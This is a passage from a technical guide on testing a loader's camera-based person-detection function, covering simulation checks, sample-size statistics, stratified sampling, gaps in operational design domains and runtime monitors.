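Standards for the sensors are also incomplete. IEC TS 62998, which Happich and colleagues consider valuable for outdoor use, helps developers evaluate a sensor system for a particular field of application. DGUV Test lists Part 3 of it among possible references for test targets, but describes that part as still under development in February 2026. Road vehicles have a separate standard for generating test cases from scenarios, ISO 34505:2025. As with ISO 34503, the loader's manufacturer could borrow from it but does not have to follow it.

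### Recorded images

A recording lets the team repeat a trial exactly. If they film row 13 once, the sun stays at 10° and the dummy takes the same steps in every replay. They can then run every new version of the software on those images and see whether an update has made detection slower.

For a function that only stops the loader, a recording is valid up to the moment the software sends the stop signal. Until then, the software has not affected the loader's movement, so a live trial would have produced the same images. The team can use the recording to check whether the triggering image comes within 1.0 s, and measure the brakes separately. During filming, a driver can reverse towards the dummy at 10 km/h and brake by hand.

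Camera height, exposure settings and lens dirt are fixed once a recording is made. Public street images are therefore of little use for testing a camera mounted 2 m above the ground at the back of a loader.

The first step of the procedure in ARRNet's *HRI* (2025) is an off-line test that runs a detector on a public set of labelled image sequences. The two main measures are precision, the share of reported people who are really there, and recall, the share of people in the images whom the detector reports. A robot must pass this test before it meets real people. ARRNet lets each project set the pass mark and suggests 0.9 for both measures only as an example.

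Recall per image can be the same for a harmless detector and a dangerous one. A recall of 0.9 can mean that the detector misses each person in one image out of ten, or that it misses one person out of ten in every image. The first failure could be tolerable, but with the second the loader would run over somebody. The team should therefore also record, for each sequence, when the software first confirmed the person.

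The scoring rule can also record a miss when the loader would have stopped for the person. By default, ARRNet counts a detection as correct if the detector's box and the labelled box overlap by at least 0.5, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the label surrounds the whole body, including hidden parts, and the detector draws a box around only the visible part. If a wall hides the lower 30% of the body, the overlap is 0.7 and the detection counts as correct. If the wall hides 60%, the overlap is 0.4 and the detection counts as a miss. The loader's team should label only the visible part, or accept any box that places the person correctly in the path.

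### Simulation and how to check it

In a simulation, the team can hold every factor in the model at an exact value, such as a sun elevation of 10°, or change one factor at a time. It can run thousands of combinations overnight, and no damage is done if the loader hits the dummy. It can also let the loader brake and see what happens next, which is not possible with a recording.

However, the simulation contains only the effects somebody has programmed. If it draws the sun as a white disc but leaves out the glare inside the lens, row 13 becomes an easy test. Water drops, reflective strips and dust lit by a floodlight pose similar problems. These are among the conditions the team would most like to simulate, because they are hard to arrange in the yard.

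The team can check the simulation by recreating real trials in it:

1. It runs row 13 several times in the yard and records positions, speed, light and camera settings.
2. It enters the recorded values, rather than the planned ones, into the simulation.
3. It gives the real and simulated images to the same version of the software.
4. It compares when the software first detects the dummy and how the confidence score rises as the loader approaches.

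Comparing only passes and failures would be too coarse. Suppose the software triggers the stop after 0.8 s in the yard and after 0.4 s in the simulation. Both results pass, but the simulation understates the time by 0.4 s, or 1.1 m of travel. In a harder condition, a simulated time of 0.7 s could then correspond to 1.1 s in reality, which is a failure.

To find the cause, the team can repeat the comparison with the sun behind the camera. If the difference disappears, the simulated glare is probably wrong. If it remains, the fault may be in the dummy, the background or the simulated image sensor. After correcting the model, the team needs to compare it with new real trials, because agreement with the trials used for the correction proves little. The new trials should include some conditions in which the real function fails, because the simulation must reproduce failures to be useful for finding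 misses.

Such a check applies only to the factors it covered. Good agreement in low sun with a clean lens does not justify using simulated results for a lens with water drops.

### Dividing the work for the loader

The costs below are relative, and they depend on what equipment the manufacturer already has.

| Place to test | What the team can control | What it cannot control or test | Main cost |
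|---|---|---|---|
| Yard, stationary loader and live person | Posture, clothing, position, concealment | Sun and weather; effects of the loader's movement; stopping | Staff time |
| Yard, moving loader and dummy | Speed, timing, manoeuvre, lens dirt | Sun and weather; natural body movement | Dummy equipment and waiting for conditions |
| Permanent outdoor stand | Speeds and relative positions | The weather, although it can wait for it; long distances; the loader's brakes | Construction and a year of operation |
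| Recorded images | Exact repetition | Any factor after filming; stopping | Filming and labelling |
| Simulation | Every factor in the model | Effects missing from the model | Building and checking the model |

The loader's team should begin with recorded images, so that no one spends time in the yard testing a detector that fails on them. It can then run the German trials with live people and a stationary loader, adding tests with a person lying down, a person crouching close to the machine, and a dirty lens. Next, it should run the rows with a moving loader, using a dummy as the target. Simulation is most useful between these steps, to find the combinations of sun angle, distance and timing that bring the detector closest to failing. The team can then repeat those combinations in the yard.

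The team should record the same kinds of data for every trial, wherever it takes place. A note that reads only "row 13, failed" is of little help six months later. With the images, scores and measured conditions, an engineer can determine whether the software failed to detect the dummy, detected it but rejected the detection, or sent the stop signal in time to a loader whose brakes were too slow.

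## How many trials are needed and what a pass shows

If the loader stops in time in all 16 rows of its pairwise set, the team can say that the function has handled every permitted pair of levels at least once. A buyer will probably want to know how often the function will miss a person in a year of work. The team can only estimate that rate, and the estimate depends on how many trials the team runs and how it chooses them.

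### What a run without a miss proves

An encounter, for this purpose, is one occasion on which the loader reverses while a person is in its path or about to enter it. Suppose the function misses the person in a fraction p of encounters, and the team draws n independent trials at random from such encounters. The probability that none of them is a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

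(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true miss rate were above this limit, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no misses in n trials. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n.

| Trials | Upper limit with no miss | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The 16 rows are not a random draw from ordinary work. Even if they were, a run with no misses would still be consistent with a miss rate of one in six encounters. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, or 62 working days at the illustrative ten minutes each.

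The team has to decide before testing starts how many misses it will accept. If it plans 60 trials, sees a miss and keeps adding trials until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A plan that allows some misses needs more trials, but a good function is less likely to fail it by bad luck. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report from the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, gives a standard formula for the number:

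n ≥ (z₁₋α·√(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β·√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable miss rate and p is the rate the team expects. The team accepts a risk α of rejecting a function whose miss rate is p, and a risk β of approving one whose miss rate is p₀. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 0.84 for a risk of 20% and 1.64 for 5%. With p₀ = 1%, p = 0.5%, α = 20% and β = 5%, the loader's test needs about 2,000 trials and allows at most 12 misses. A test that allows no misses needs 299 trials for the same p₀ and β, but a function with a true miss rate of 0.5% would fail it 78% of the time.

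Confirming a stated failure rate within a narrow margin takes even more trials. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, calculate that confirming a claimed rate of 5% to within half a percentage point requires 9,326 trials with at most 513 failures, even with both risks set at a generous 20%. Since 513 failures are 5.5% of the trials, a system with a true failure rate of 5.5% would pass about half the time.

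### Counting the trials in GS-BAU-71

GS-BAU-71 allows no misses, so the first formula applies. The number of trials with a person in full view depends on how one reads the text. At the three nearest of the 20 positions that DGUV Test requires, the person stands in three orientations, facing the sensor, side-on and with their back to it. At each of the other 17, the person takes up two postures chosen at random from six. "In each case" the person wears a vest and helmet once and goes without them once.

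If every posture at every position needs both kinds of clothing, the minimum is

3 × 3 × 2 + 17 × 2 × 2 = 18 + 68 = 86 trials

A tester could also assign one orientation to each of the nearest positions and wear the vest for only one of the two postures at the other positions. That gives 3 × 2 + 17 × 2 = 40 trials, the number included in the minimum of 80 for the whole procedure. Only the German text is binding. DGUV Test's *Grundsätze für die Prüfung von Personenerkennungssystemen für Erdbaumaschinen* (2023), the superseded German edition, has the same numbers and specifies "jeweils drei Stellungen" (three orientations in each case). This wording supports the higher count, at least for the nearest positions.

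If a system completed 86 independent trials without a miss, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 3.4%. With 40 trials, the limit would be 7.2%. In 86 trials, a system that misses one person in a hundred has a 42% chance of passing, and one that misses one in a thousand has an 8% chance of failing. A manufacturer could improve its chances by repeating the test until the system passes. DGUV Test limits this by requiring a technical modification after a critical deviation, and proof that the modification has fixed the deviation.

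### One person on one site

The 3.4% is optimistic because the trials are not independent. GS-BAU-71 does not require a second person, so the same person may be used in all 86. A network might always miss one adult in 20, perhaps because of their build and the clothes they usually wear, and always detect the other 19. If the tester picks one person at random for the whole series, this network has a 95% chance of passing all 86 trials, and it would have the same chance of passing 860. The series therefore provides only as much evidence about people in general as one trial, and the formula gives a limit of 95% for n = 1.

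The site has the same effect. All 86 trials may take place on one afternoon, against the same fence, with one camera unit. Changing the person's position and orientation helps because it varies some of the possible causes of a miss. But the tester chooses the positions to cover the warning area, and they may not match where people actually stand.

Statisticians have a correction for trials that come in groups. If each group has m trials whose results have a correlation of ρ, then n trials are worth roughly

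n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the loader's team runs 3,000 trials on 30 days, 100 a day, and ρ is only 0.05. The series is then worth about 500 trials, and a clean run gives a limit of 0.6% instead of 0.1%. A clean run also contains no information about ρ, since the team can see that misses cluster on certain days only if there are misses. It is therefore better to spread the trials over many people, days and places than to repeat them quickly. Sixty people tested once each are better evidence about people than one person tested 3,000 times.

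### Why the mix of conditions changes the score

Even independent trials give the wrong rate if their conditions occur in the wrong proportions. Wiesbrock's example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two testers each choose 1,000 pictures. One takes 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. The other takes 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and in that mix the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have obtained this figure by weighting the separate results for cats and dogs by the real proportions.

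The loader's pairwise set is an extreme case of this problem. Five of its first 15 rows have a person lying down, a much higher proportion than anyone would expect among people behind a loader.

Wiesbrock and Großmann tried different ways of selecting pictures from PETA, a collection of pedestrian pictures labelled with attributes such as age and clothing. The developer put their network's accuracy at about 95.5%. A uniform selection, with all attribute values equally common, gave a clearly different result. Selecting pictures according to how often each attribute occurs gave a result much closer to the developer's figure, and including the links between attributes brought it closer still. It made little difference whether the researchers took the frequencies of single attributes from the collection or estimated them from public statistics and their own experience.

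That last result is encouraging for a team with only rough figures. However, the researchers drew all their test pictures from the training data and compared their results with the developer's own accuracy figure. They showed that a selection with realistic proportions reproduces that figure, but did not establish whether the system would be as accurate on a street. Wiesbrock also cites experiments by Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024) as evidence that rough statistical models beat combinatorial selection, but he is one of those colleagues, so this is not independent support.

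### Modelling how often conditions occur

Weighting needs a probability for every permitted combination of conditions. The loader has 18,468 of these, so there are too many probabilities to estimate individually. Wiesbrock's method, which he calls a probabilistically extended ontology, derives them from a smaller number of estimates. He demonstrates it on automatic train operation.

1. **Ontology.** The team lists the things that can occur, their attributes and the classes of each attribute, much as in a factor catalogue. A combination of classes is an abstract test case, which corresponds to a test condition on the loader.
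2. **Marginal probabilities.** For each attribute, the team states how often each class occurs, ignoring everything else. Winter gets 0.25, for example. For wind, the team can enter a standard distribution and let the program work out how often each speed class occurs.
3. **Dependencies.** Some are logical, such as no snow in hot weather. Others are functional: the temperature over a day roughly follows an arch with its peak around midday. The program then looks for joint probabilities that keep both sets of marginal probabilities and lie as close to the arch as possible. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem. A noise setting widens the band around the arch without altering the marginals.
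4. **Completion to a Bayesian network.** A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probabilities at each node depend on the choices at the nodes before it. The program sorts the attributes so that each comes after those it depends on, then calculates the conditional probabilities. The team never has to fill in these tables by hand, and the program can recalculate them when somebody splits a class.
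5. **Sampling.** The program draws abstract test cases from the network and turns them into concrete ones by choosing a value within each class. "Fast", defined as 50 to 150 km/h, might become 87 km/h.
6. **Stopping rules.** The team stops refining the classes when it expects the same failure rate throughout each class. It stops testing when it has run the number of trials that its target miss rate and accepted risks require.

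Most of the difficulty for the loader is in the third step. Suppose 20% of encounters happen under floodlights at 20 lux, and the lens is soiled in 30%. If the two conditions were unrelated, they would coincide in 6% of encounters. But in the yard, dust builds up over the shift and daylight fades towards the end of it, so the two tend to coincide. These two percentages alone allow any overlap from 0 to 20%. If the function misses 10% of people when both conditions occur and 0.2% otherwise, the overall miss rate is 0.8% with an overlap of 6%, but 2.2% with an overlap of 20%. The noise setting determines which miss rate results, so the team should base it on records from the yard.

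Weather services can supply figures for rain and wind, but not for how often fitters are present. In his example, Wiesbrock models a train and cars, using uniform distributions for their behaviour, and leaves the movement of pedestrians to the reader. The loader's team would have to record images from the rear camera for a few weeks and have somebody count the people in them. The detector should not do the counting, because it would omit everyone it fails to detect.

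Wiesbrock reports exploratory use of the method in a railway research project but gives no results for a detector. He says the next steps are an in-depth trial on an AI system and a comparison with conventional methods. The statistics behind the method are sound and mostly standard. It is still unclear whether a machine builder can produce a model good enough to be worth the effort.

### Rare conditions need deliberate coverage

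Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial testing supports no valid conclusion about an AI system without statistical information about where the system will work. He wants critical and normal situations to enter the test set "according to their probability of occurrence". In Wiesbrock and Großmann's experiment with COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, an object detector's accuracy on combinatorial test sets did not match its stated accuracy. The sets became less like the training data as the required coverage rose from pairs to triples and quadruples.

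This objection is right about quoting a miss rate from a pairwise set. It is weaker against using the set to look for failures, because a covering set is not meant to reproduce an average. A representative sample is also poor at finding rare failures. Suppose a fitter is lying behind the loader in one encounter out of 1,000. A representative sample of 3,000 trials would contain three such cases on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. If it contains three and the function detects the fitter each time, the upper limit on the function's miss rate for people lying down is still 63%.

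How often a situation occurs is also a poor guide to how harmful a miss would be. A single average counts all misses equally, but when the loader fails to stop, someone walking past may jump aside, while the fitter on the ground probably cannot.

Wiesbrock describes a version of this problem in which a detector must miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with light skin far less often than that, but misses people with dark skin at twice the allowed rate. If the two groups are equally large, the average is about at the limit and the detector passes. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately, and that testers should sample within each group to prove it. The same reasoning applies to fitters on the ground, and a team that follows it has to include them in tests far more often than they occur in operation.

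### A combined plan for the loader

The loader's team therefore runs its 16 pairwise rows first, to find and correct failures, and then estimates the miss rate only from a separate series of trials. Each time the team retrains the network, it has to start the series again with new trials, because the old ones tested a different function.

For the series, the team divides the encounters into four groups and samples within each group according to its estimates for the yard. This is stratified sampling, which Wiesbrock and Großmann also recommend. A "poor view" means 20 lux, low sun or a soiled lens. The team has set two requirements in advance, each to be shown with 95% confidence. The overall miss rate must be below 1%, and the miss rate in every group must be below 2%. All figures are illustrative.

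| Group | Share of encounters | Trials | Misses | Measured miss rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, good view | 80% | 600 | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| Upright, poor view | 15% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Crouching or lying, good view | 4% | 300 | 1 | 0.33% | 1.6% |
| Crouching or lying, poor view | 1% | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

Ten misses in 1,800 trials are 0.56%, but this figure depends on how the team happened to divide the trials. Weighting each group's rate by its share of encounters gives

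0.80 × 0% + 0.15 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 0.33% + 0.01 × 2.0% ≈ 0.11%

The upper limit needs more care because any of the four limits in the table could be wrong. If the team calculates each at 98.75% confidence, all four hold at once with at least 95% confidence, and their weighted sum is just under 1%. The function meets the overall requirement but fails in the last group, where the limit is nearly twice the permitted 2%, so the manufacturer has to improve the function for those conditions or keep the loader from reversing in them.

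A purely representative sample of 1,800 trials would have included about 18 from that group. If the true miss rate in the group were 2%, there would be a 70% chance of seeing no misses in those trials.

Dividing the trials between groups is a compromise between measuring the overall failure rate precisely and setting a separate limit for each group. To measure the overall rate as precisely as possible, the team would use Neyman allocation, which gives more trials to groups that are common or have variable results. Wiesbrock and Großmann set the number in proportion to φ·μ(1 − μ), where φ is the group's share and μ its failure rate. For a group without failures, they enter a rate of 1/(n + 1) so that the formula does not assign it zero trials. The team should instead use the textbook rule, which takes the square root of μ(1 − μ). Neither version guarantees enough trials to set a separate limit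 for each group. A limit of 2% requires at least 149 trials without a failure in a group, however rare the group is.

The shares also need checking. If the last group makes up 5% of encounters instead of 1%, and the first group's share falls by the same amount, the weighted miss rate rises from 0.11% to 0.19%. The separate limits do not change if the mix of conditions within each group stays the same.

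The team can reuse this arithmetic when a customer's yard has a different mix. Wiesbrock suggests re-weighting existing results in the same way, including those from combinatorial tests. Re-weighting works only if the old tests include cases from every group that matters, and the team also has to recalculate the uncertainty. The 16 pairwise rows are far too few for re-weighting.

At ten minutes per trial, the series takes about 38 working days, plus time spent waiting for low sun. Recorded images can supply many of the trials if they show different people on different days, but repeated replays of one recording count as a single trial.

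### From misses per encounter to failures per hour

The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 instead grades the safety-related parts of a control system by how often they fail dangerously per hour. Its performance level d, for example, requires an average of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. A miss rate of 0.1% per encounter cannot be compared with this figure directly, because it doesn't include the number of encounters per hour.

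The two numbers also describe different failures. The hourly figure covers components that break, so a camera system can meet level d in this respect and still miss one crouching fitter in 50 while every component is working. DGUV Test also treats detection rates and functional safety separately and gives no formula for converting one into the other.

The missing link is the number of encounters per hour. Wiesbrock describes the calculation for a railway: a risk analysis estimates how many people will be on the track in a given number of operating hours, and the safety requirement then determines what share of them the system must detect. For the loader,

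dangerous misses per hour = encounters per hour × miss rate per encounter × share of misses that nobody else prevents

If the yard's records show one encounter in every two operating hours, a weighted miss rate of 0.11% means that the function misses somebody about once in 1,850 hours, roughly a year of single-shift work. This rate is more than 500 times what level d allows for dangerous hardware failures. To match the level d rate with the camera alone, the function could miss only two people in a million encounters, and showing this would take 1.5 million independent trials without a miss.

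The last factor in the formula can reduce the gap. If the driver sees and stops for 99 of every 100 people whom the function misses, one dangerous miss occurs in about 185,000 hours. But a driver looking into low sun is likely to overlook the same fitter that the camera misses, so the team would have to estimate this factor separately for each group of conditions. It will probably be least favourable in the group where the function is weakest.

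A fitter who works behind the loader for ten minutes while it reverses eight times has eight encounters with it. If the network cannot recognise him in that posture, it may miss him in all eight. The average number of misses per hour stays the same, but they come in clusters.

Even with these figures, someone has to decide what total is acceptable. The hourly limits in ISO 13849-1 apply to failures of the control system, and it is debatable whether a recognition function should meet the same limits, share them with the hardware or have its own target. The loader's manufacturer should settle this with the notified body before testing begins, because the answer determines whether the plan needs hundreds of trials or millions.

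## Finding the conditions the catalogue has missed

Every figure the loader's team has produced so far, from the 349 covered pairs to the weighted miss rate, depends on the ten factors in its catalogue. If the team adds an eleventh factor, the test set will no longer be complete, even though none of the trials has changed.

In a railway example, Sahu and Carlan trained a network to mark the track in images taken from trains and trams, then checked which pairs of labels occurred together in the data. They found 712 of the 714 possible pairs, or 99.7%. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so this coverage figure could not show that fog was missing. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score, which measures how well the marked areas overlap the true ones, fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

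### Unlisted factors and coarse levels

Suppose the team runs row 1 of its pairwise set twenty times. A person in dark clothing walks towards the loader from 10 m away, at 20 lux, and the lens is clean. The function misses the person in five trials. All twenty trials are the same under the catalogue, but the records show that the loader had just left a heated workshop before six of them, and all five misses are among those six. Moist air in the camera housing had condensed on the inside of the cold glass, where wiping cannot remove it.

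If the workshop were irrelevant, the probability of all five misses falling among those six trials would be 6/15,504, or about 0.04%. The pattern could still be a coincidence, because the team found it by searching its records, and anyone who compares enough quantities will find one. The team should therefore run new trials, some straight from the workshop and some an hour later.

An unlisted factor usually shows up as misses in some trials of a row but not others, and only if the factor happens to vary during testing. In July the glass would have stayed clear, and row 1 would have passed twenty times. The team can improve its chances of finding such factors by spreading trials over the seasons and recording the air temperature and the time since the engine started.

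When a level is too coarse, the misses correlate with a quantity that is already in the catalogue. For example, the function may work at 20 lux and at 10,000 lux but fail at 300 lux. To see this, the team has to plot detection time against the measured lux instead of sorting the results by level. If it then adds 300 lux as a fourth level of light, it has 25 new pairs to cover. Three more rows can cover them, because each row can combine 300 lux with a different level of every three-level factor.

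### Shadows, reflections and merged outlines

Some conditions arise only when objects are combined. With the sun 10° above the horizon, a parked machine 3.5 m high casts a shadow about 20 m long. At 15 m from the machine, the shadow reaches 0.86 m above the ground, so a person standing there is in shadow up to the waist and sunlit above. The catalogue includes the low sun, the parked machine and the person, but not the edge of the shadow across the person's body. A puddle can add an upside-down reflection, and a person carrying a sheet of plywood may appear as one shape with it.

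The results show that the function detects the same person in the same light in every arrangement of objects but one. The team can find the cause by moving one object at a time. If the misses stop when the team moves a parked machine two metres to the side, it adds a factor for the relation between the person and the surroundings, such as "outline", with the levels "free", "crossed by a shadow" and "joined to another object".

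*The Machine Vision Iceberg Explained* (Padusinski, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to search for such causes. It sorts everything in an image into seven "granularity orders", from the whole domain down to patterns on a surface.

| Order | Content | On the loader (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| +3, domain | Type of surroundings | Gravel yard |
| +2, scene | Everything present at one moment | Wash bay with parked lorries |
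| +1, group | Similar objects together | Two fitters side by side |
| 0, instance | A single object | One fitter |
| −1, module | The side that faces the camera | His back |
| −2, component | A part that identifies the object | An arm above a tyre |
| −3, element | Patterns and surface features | Reflective strips |

The tester marks each object in a recording as recognised, misclassified or unrecognised, and marks any detection that matches no real object as a phantom. A graph then connects each object to its parts and its surroundings. If the function recognises a fitter's back in front of the workshop but not in front of the wash bay, the two chains in the graph differ only in the background, at order +2, so the team should investigate the background before collecting more pictures of fitters.

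Padusinski and colleagues tried this by hand on three existing networks. One scenario, meant to test whether a driving system recognises a person crossing the road, failed repeatedly. The network mistook a speed-limit marking painted on the road for a car, so the vehicle stopped before it had to react to the person. In another, a lidar network labelled a road beside a flat meadow as vegetation beyond about 5 m, although it recognised similar roads between buildings. Its training data contained few open scenes.

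Both cases show how a tester can blame the wrong object. They don't show that using the seven orders reveals more causes than an experienced engineer would find, because Padusinski and colleagues did not compare the method with any other. Labelling every image at seven orders by hand is also too much work, and they name automation as the next step. The loader's team can still use the table as a checklist for the few trials they can't explain.

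### Words that two teams read differently

The catalogue specifies a soiled lens as one that blocks 10% of the light. The manufacturer's testers spray on an even film that dims the whole picture by 10%. The camera supplier's testers stick an opaque patch over 10% of the glass, which hides part of the view completely. Both teams have followed the catalogue. If the manufacturer reports one miss in 30 trials and the supplier reports nine, each set of results looks consistent on its own, and the teams may spend weeks looking for a difference in the software.

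When two sites disagree on the same row, they therefore have reason to compare pictures before they compare code. Each team sets up the row and sends ten images of it to the other team. Once they have found the difference, they add a reference photograph and a measuring procedure to the catalogue. If both the film and the patch occur in the yard, the teams make them separate levels.

Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues report in *Setting AI in context* (2022) that such misunderstandings are common in the car industry. They interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving, including seven at two suppliers and four at three car makers, and checked the findings with a focus group of four. The interviewees had no agreed meaning for phrases such as "good weather conditions". They also said that colleagues often fail to label assumptions, so developers can't tell them from facts. Function developers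 often don't help define the conditions and get them second-hand, as text.

One interviewee described deriving the ODD from the intended uses, while another began with an ODD and looked for uses that fit it. The interviewees knew of no criterion for a complete ODD and no good practice for telling whether a system is still operating in its intended context. When conditions changed during development, there was often no feedback loop to check whether the change was acceptable.

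The sample is small and almost entirely automotive. The interviews took place before ISO 34503 appeared, so the complaint about missing standards is partly out of date. A shared taxonomy does not solve the other problems. Two teams can both use ISO's term for dust and still put different things on the lens. The loader's team could add a column to its catalogue to record whether each limit was measured, taken from a standard or assumed, and who can explain it.

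### Measuring the test data

Data quality metrics are numbers that describe a set of test images, such as the share of possible label pairs that appear in it. Sahu and Carlan measure the data with one metric, add images where the value is too low, and test the network on the new images. If the network's performance drops, the additions have exposed a weakness. Sahu and Carlan repeat these steps with a different metric because each one leaves something unmeasured.

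On a public collection of traffic signs, their network at first missed 3.3% of stop signs. The labels did not include snow, and adding artificial snow to the images raised the miss rate to 32.6%. In the railway example, random noise of the kind a poor sensor produces cut the score from 57.9% to less than 5%.

A large drop in performance is not enough to justify a new factor. Sahu and Carlan also altered images to produce patterns of activity inside the network that the test set had not produced, and the network missed 98.3% of the stop signs in those images. Such images may never occur on a road, and Sahu and Carlan say that engineers should check whether artificial inputs could. Even the fog result may partly reflect how the fog was drawn. For the loader, a drop on artificially fogged images is a reason to take pictures in real fog with the real camera.

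Pair coverage also counts a pair as present if it occurs in only one image. Rabe's 2026 doctoral research proposal, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, therefore separates three properties. A dataset is complete if every scenario in the ODD has at least one data point, has sufficient support if every scenario has enough data points, and is well distributed if it represents the ODD without bias. The loader's training set might contain 400 pictures of people crouching at 20 lux and still be poorly distributed, because they all show the same fitter on the same evening.

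To check these properties, Rabe traces in both directions between the dataset and the ODD. He starts with a description in plain language, breaks it into dimensions such as road type and weather, and defines the permitted scenarios formally. He then links each scenario to the data that represent it. Finally, he compares an existing dataset with the scenarios and adapts it by removing data that the ODD does not require and collecting what is missing.

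Tracing from the ODD to the images finds conditions that have no data. Tracing from the images back to the ODD is more useful for finding gaps in the catalogue, because an image that fits no scenario shows something nobody described. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found many such images in a public dataset for detecting runways during landing. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay inside the ODD they chose, and they removed the rest before training.

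That is reasonable for an experiment, but the loader's team should look at such images before deleting them. If a third of the images from the yard lie outside the written ODD, the machine may well be working outside it a third of the time. Rabe has not yet tested his method on real datasets, so it is unclear how much work the mapping takes or how many gaps it finds.

### Deriving operating conditions from recorded data

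Another approach is to record what happens and compute the boundary of the ODD afterwards. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat every recorded condition as a point in a space with one axis for each measured quantity. Around each point they place a bell-shaped function whose value falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. If dᵢ is the distance to point i, in units of that function's width, the affinity of a new condition to that point is

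αᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2)

and its affinity to the whole ODD is

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_N)

Suppose a new combination of light and lens dirt lies one width from one recorded condition and two widths from another. Its affinities to them are 0.61 and 0.14, which combine to give α = 0.66. A condition three widths from its only neighbour has an α of 0.01. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its α reaches a threshold. The method uses held-back recordings to set this threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of them, such as 10%. If engineers have marked some conditions as outside the ODD, the program narrows the nearest functions until α is low enough for those conditions.

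Christensen and colleagues tested the method on invented domains and on data for two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The true ODD was known, so they could count errors. More than 99% of the conditions that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the 10% setting it recognised only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. They also removed a region from the vertical system's ODD and compared the method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses the data. The hull wrongly included 54.7% of the test points in that region. The method included 4.2%, and 0.55% when it also had examples of excluded conditions.

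Those errors are mostly on the cautious side, but Christensen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. The method shows where data are dense, which does not establish that operation there is safe. If drivers reverse with a filthy lens every afternoon, the computed ODD will include filthy lenses. The method also cannot add an axis, so it will miss condensation until somebody records temperature or the state of the glass.

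The loader's team can compare the result with its written ODD. Recorded conditions outside the written ODD need an explanation, and parts of the written ODD without recordings need tests. The trials used tables of aircraft states rather than images, so the team would first have to convert its images into numbers such as lux and visibility.

### Monitors that notice when the machine has left its ODD

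All these checks take place before or between periods of work. During work, a monitor has to detect unsuitable conditions as they arise. Dario and colleagues distinguish three types:

- An **ODD monitor** compares measured conditions with the written limits.
- An **out-of-distribution monitor** checks whether the input resembles the training data.
- An **out-of-model-scope monitor** looks for signs of error in the network's output or internal values.

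In their runway experiment, the ODD required clear daylight without fog or rain. The dataset had no weather records, so the ODD monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude. The researchers then brightened, blurred and fogged the test images and added noise. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes because they did not affect the position and attitude data. Similarly, a light meter on the loader would still read 10,000 lux while mud covered the camera lens.

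Germany's DLR tested two such monitors in flight, as Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) report in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. The team used a drone to represent an air taxi that must not land on people, and mannequins to represent the people. The ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s, camera angles within 10° of vertical and a geofenced area. The drone recorded 6,993 images in twelve flights, and the team labelled a random sample of 587.

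| | All flights | Inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Half of the flights deliberately broke a limit, for example at 80 m or with the camera tilted by 45°, so the size of the improvement depends on the choice of flights. The limits did separate easier conditions from harder ones, but staying inside an ODD is not enough, since the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins there.

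On the last flight, three layers of clear tape over the lens blurred the image, although height, speed and camera angle were within their limits. The second monitor measured brightness, saturation, contrast and the share of pixels on sharp edges. Only the share of pixels on sharp edges revealed the blur. It was at most 0.01 on this flight and at least 0.1 on the others.

The gap was wide partly because the drone flew over the same airfield each time. In the yard, a smooth gravel heap that fills the view also has few edges, so the same threshold could cause false alarms. A monitor that checks once a minute and gives a false alarm on 1% of checks stops the loader about five times in an eight-hour shift, and the driver will soon look for a way to switch it off.

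### Vision-language models as ODD sensors

A separate sensor or detector for every condition in a catalogue would be expensive. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) asked whether vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, could recognise these conditions without special training. With such a model, adding a condition means adding a line to its instructions.

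They collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, including types of rain, road damage and markings, and tested four models. In a second test, the models had to find a smaller set of common objects in Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street scenes.

| Model | Recall, all 232 concepts | Recall, weather | Recall, street scenes | Precision, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
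| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

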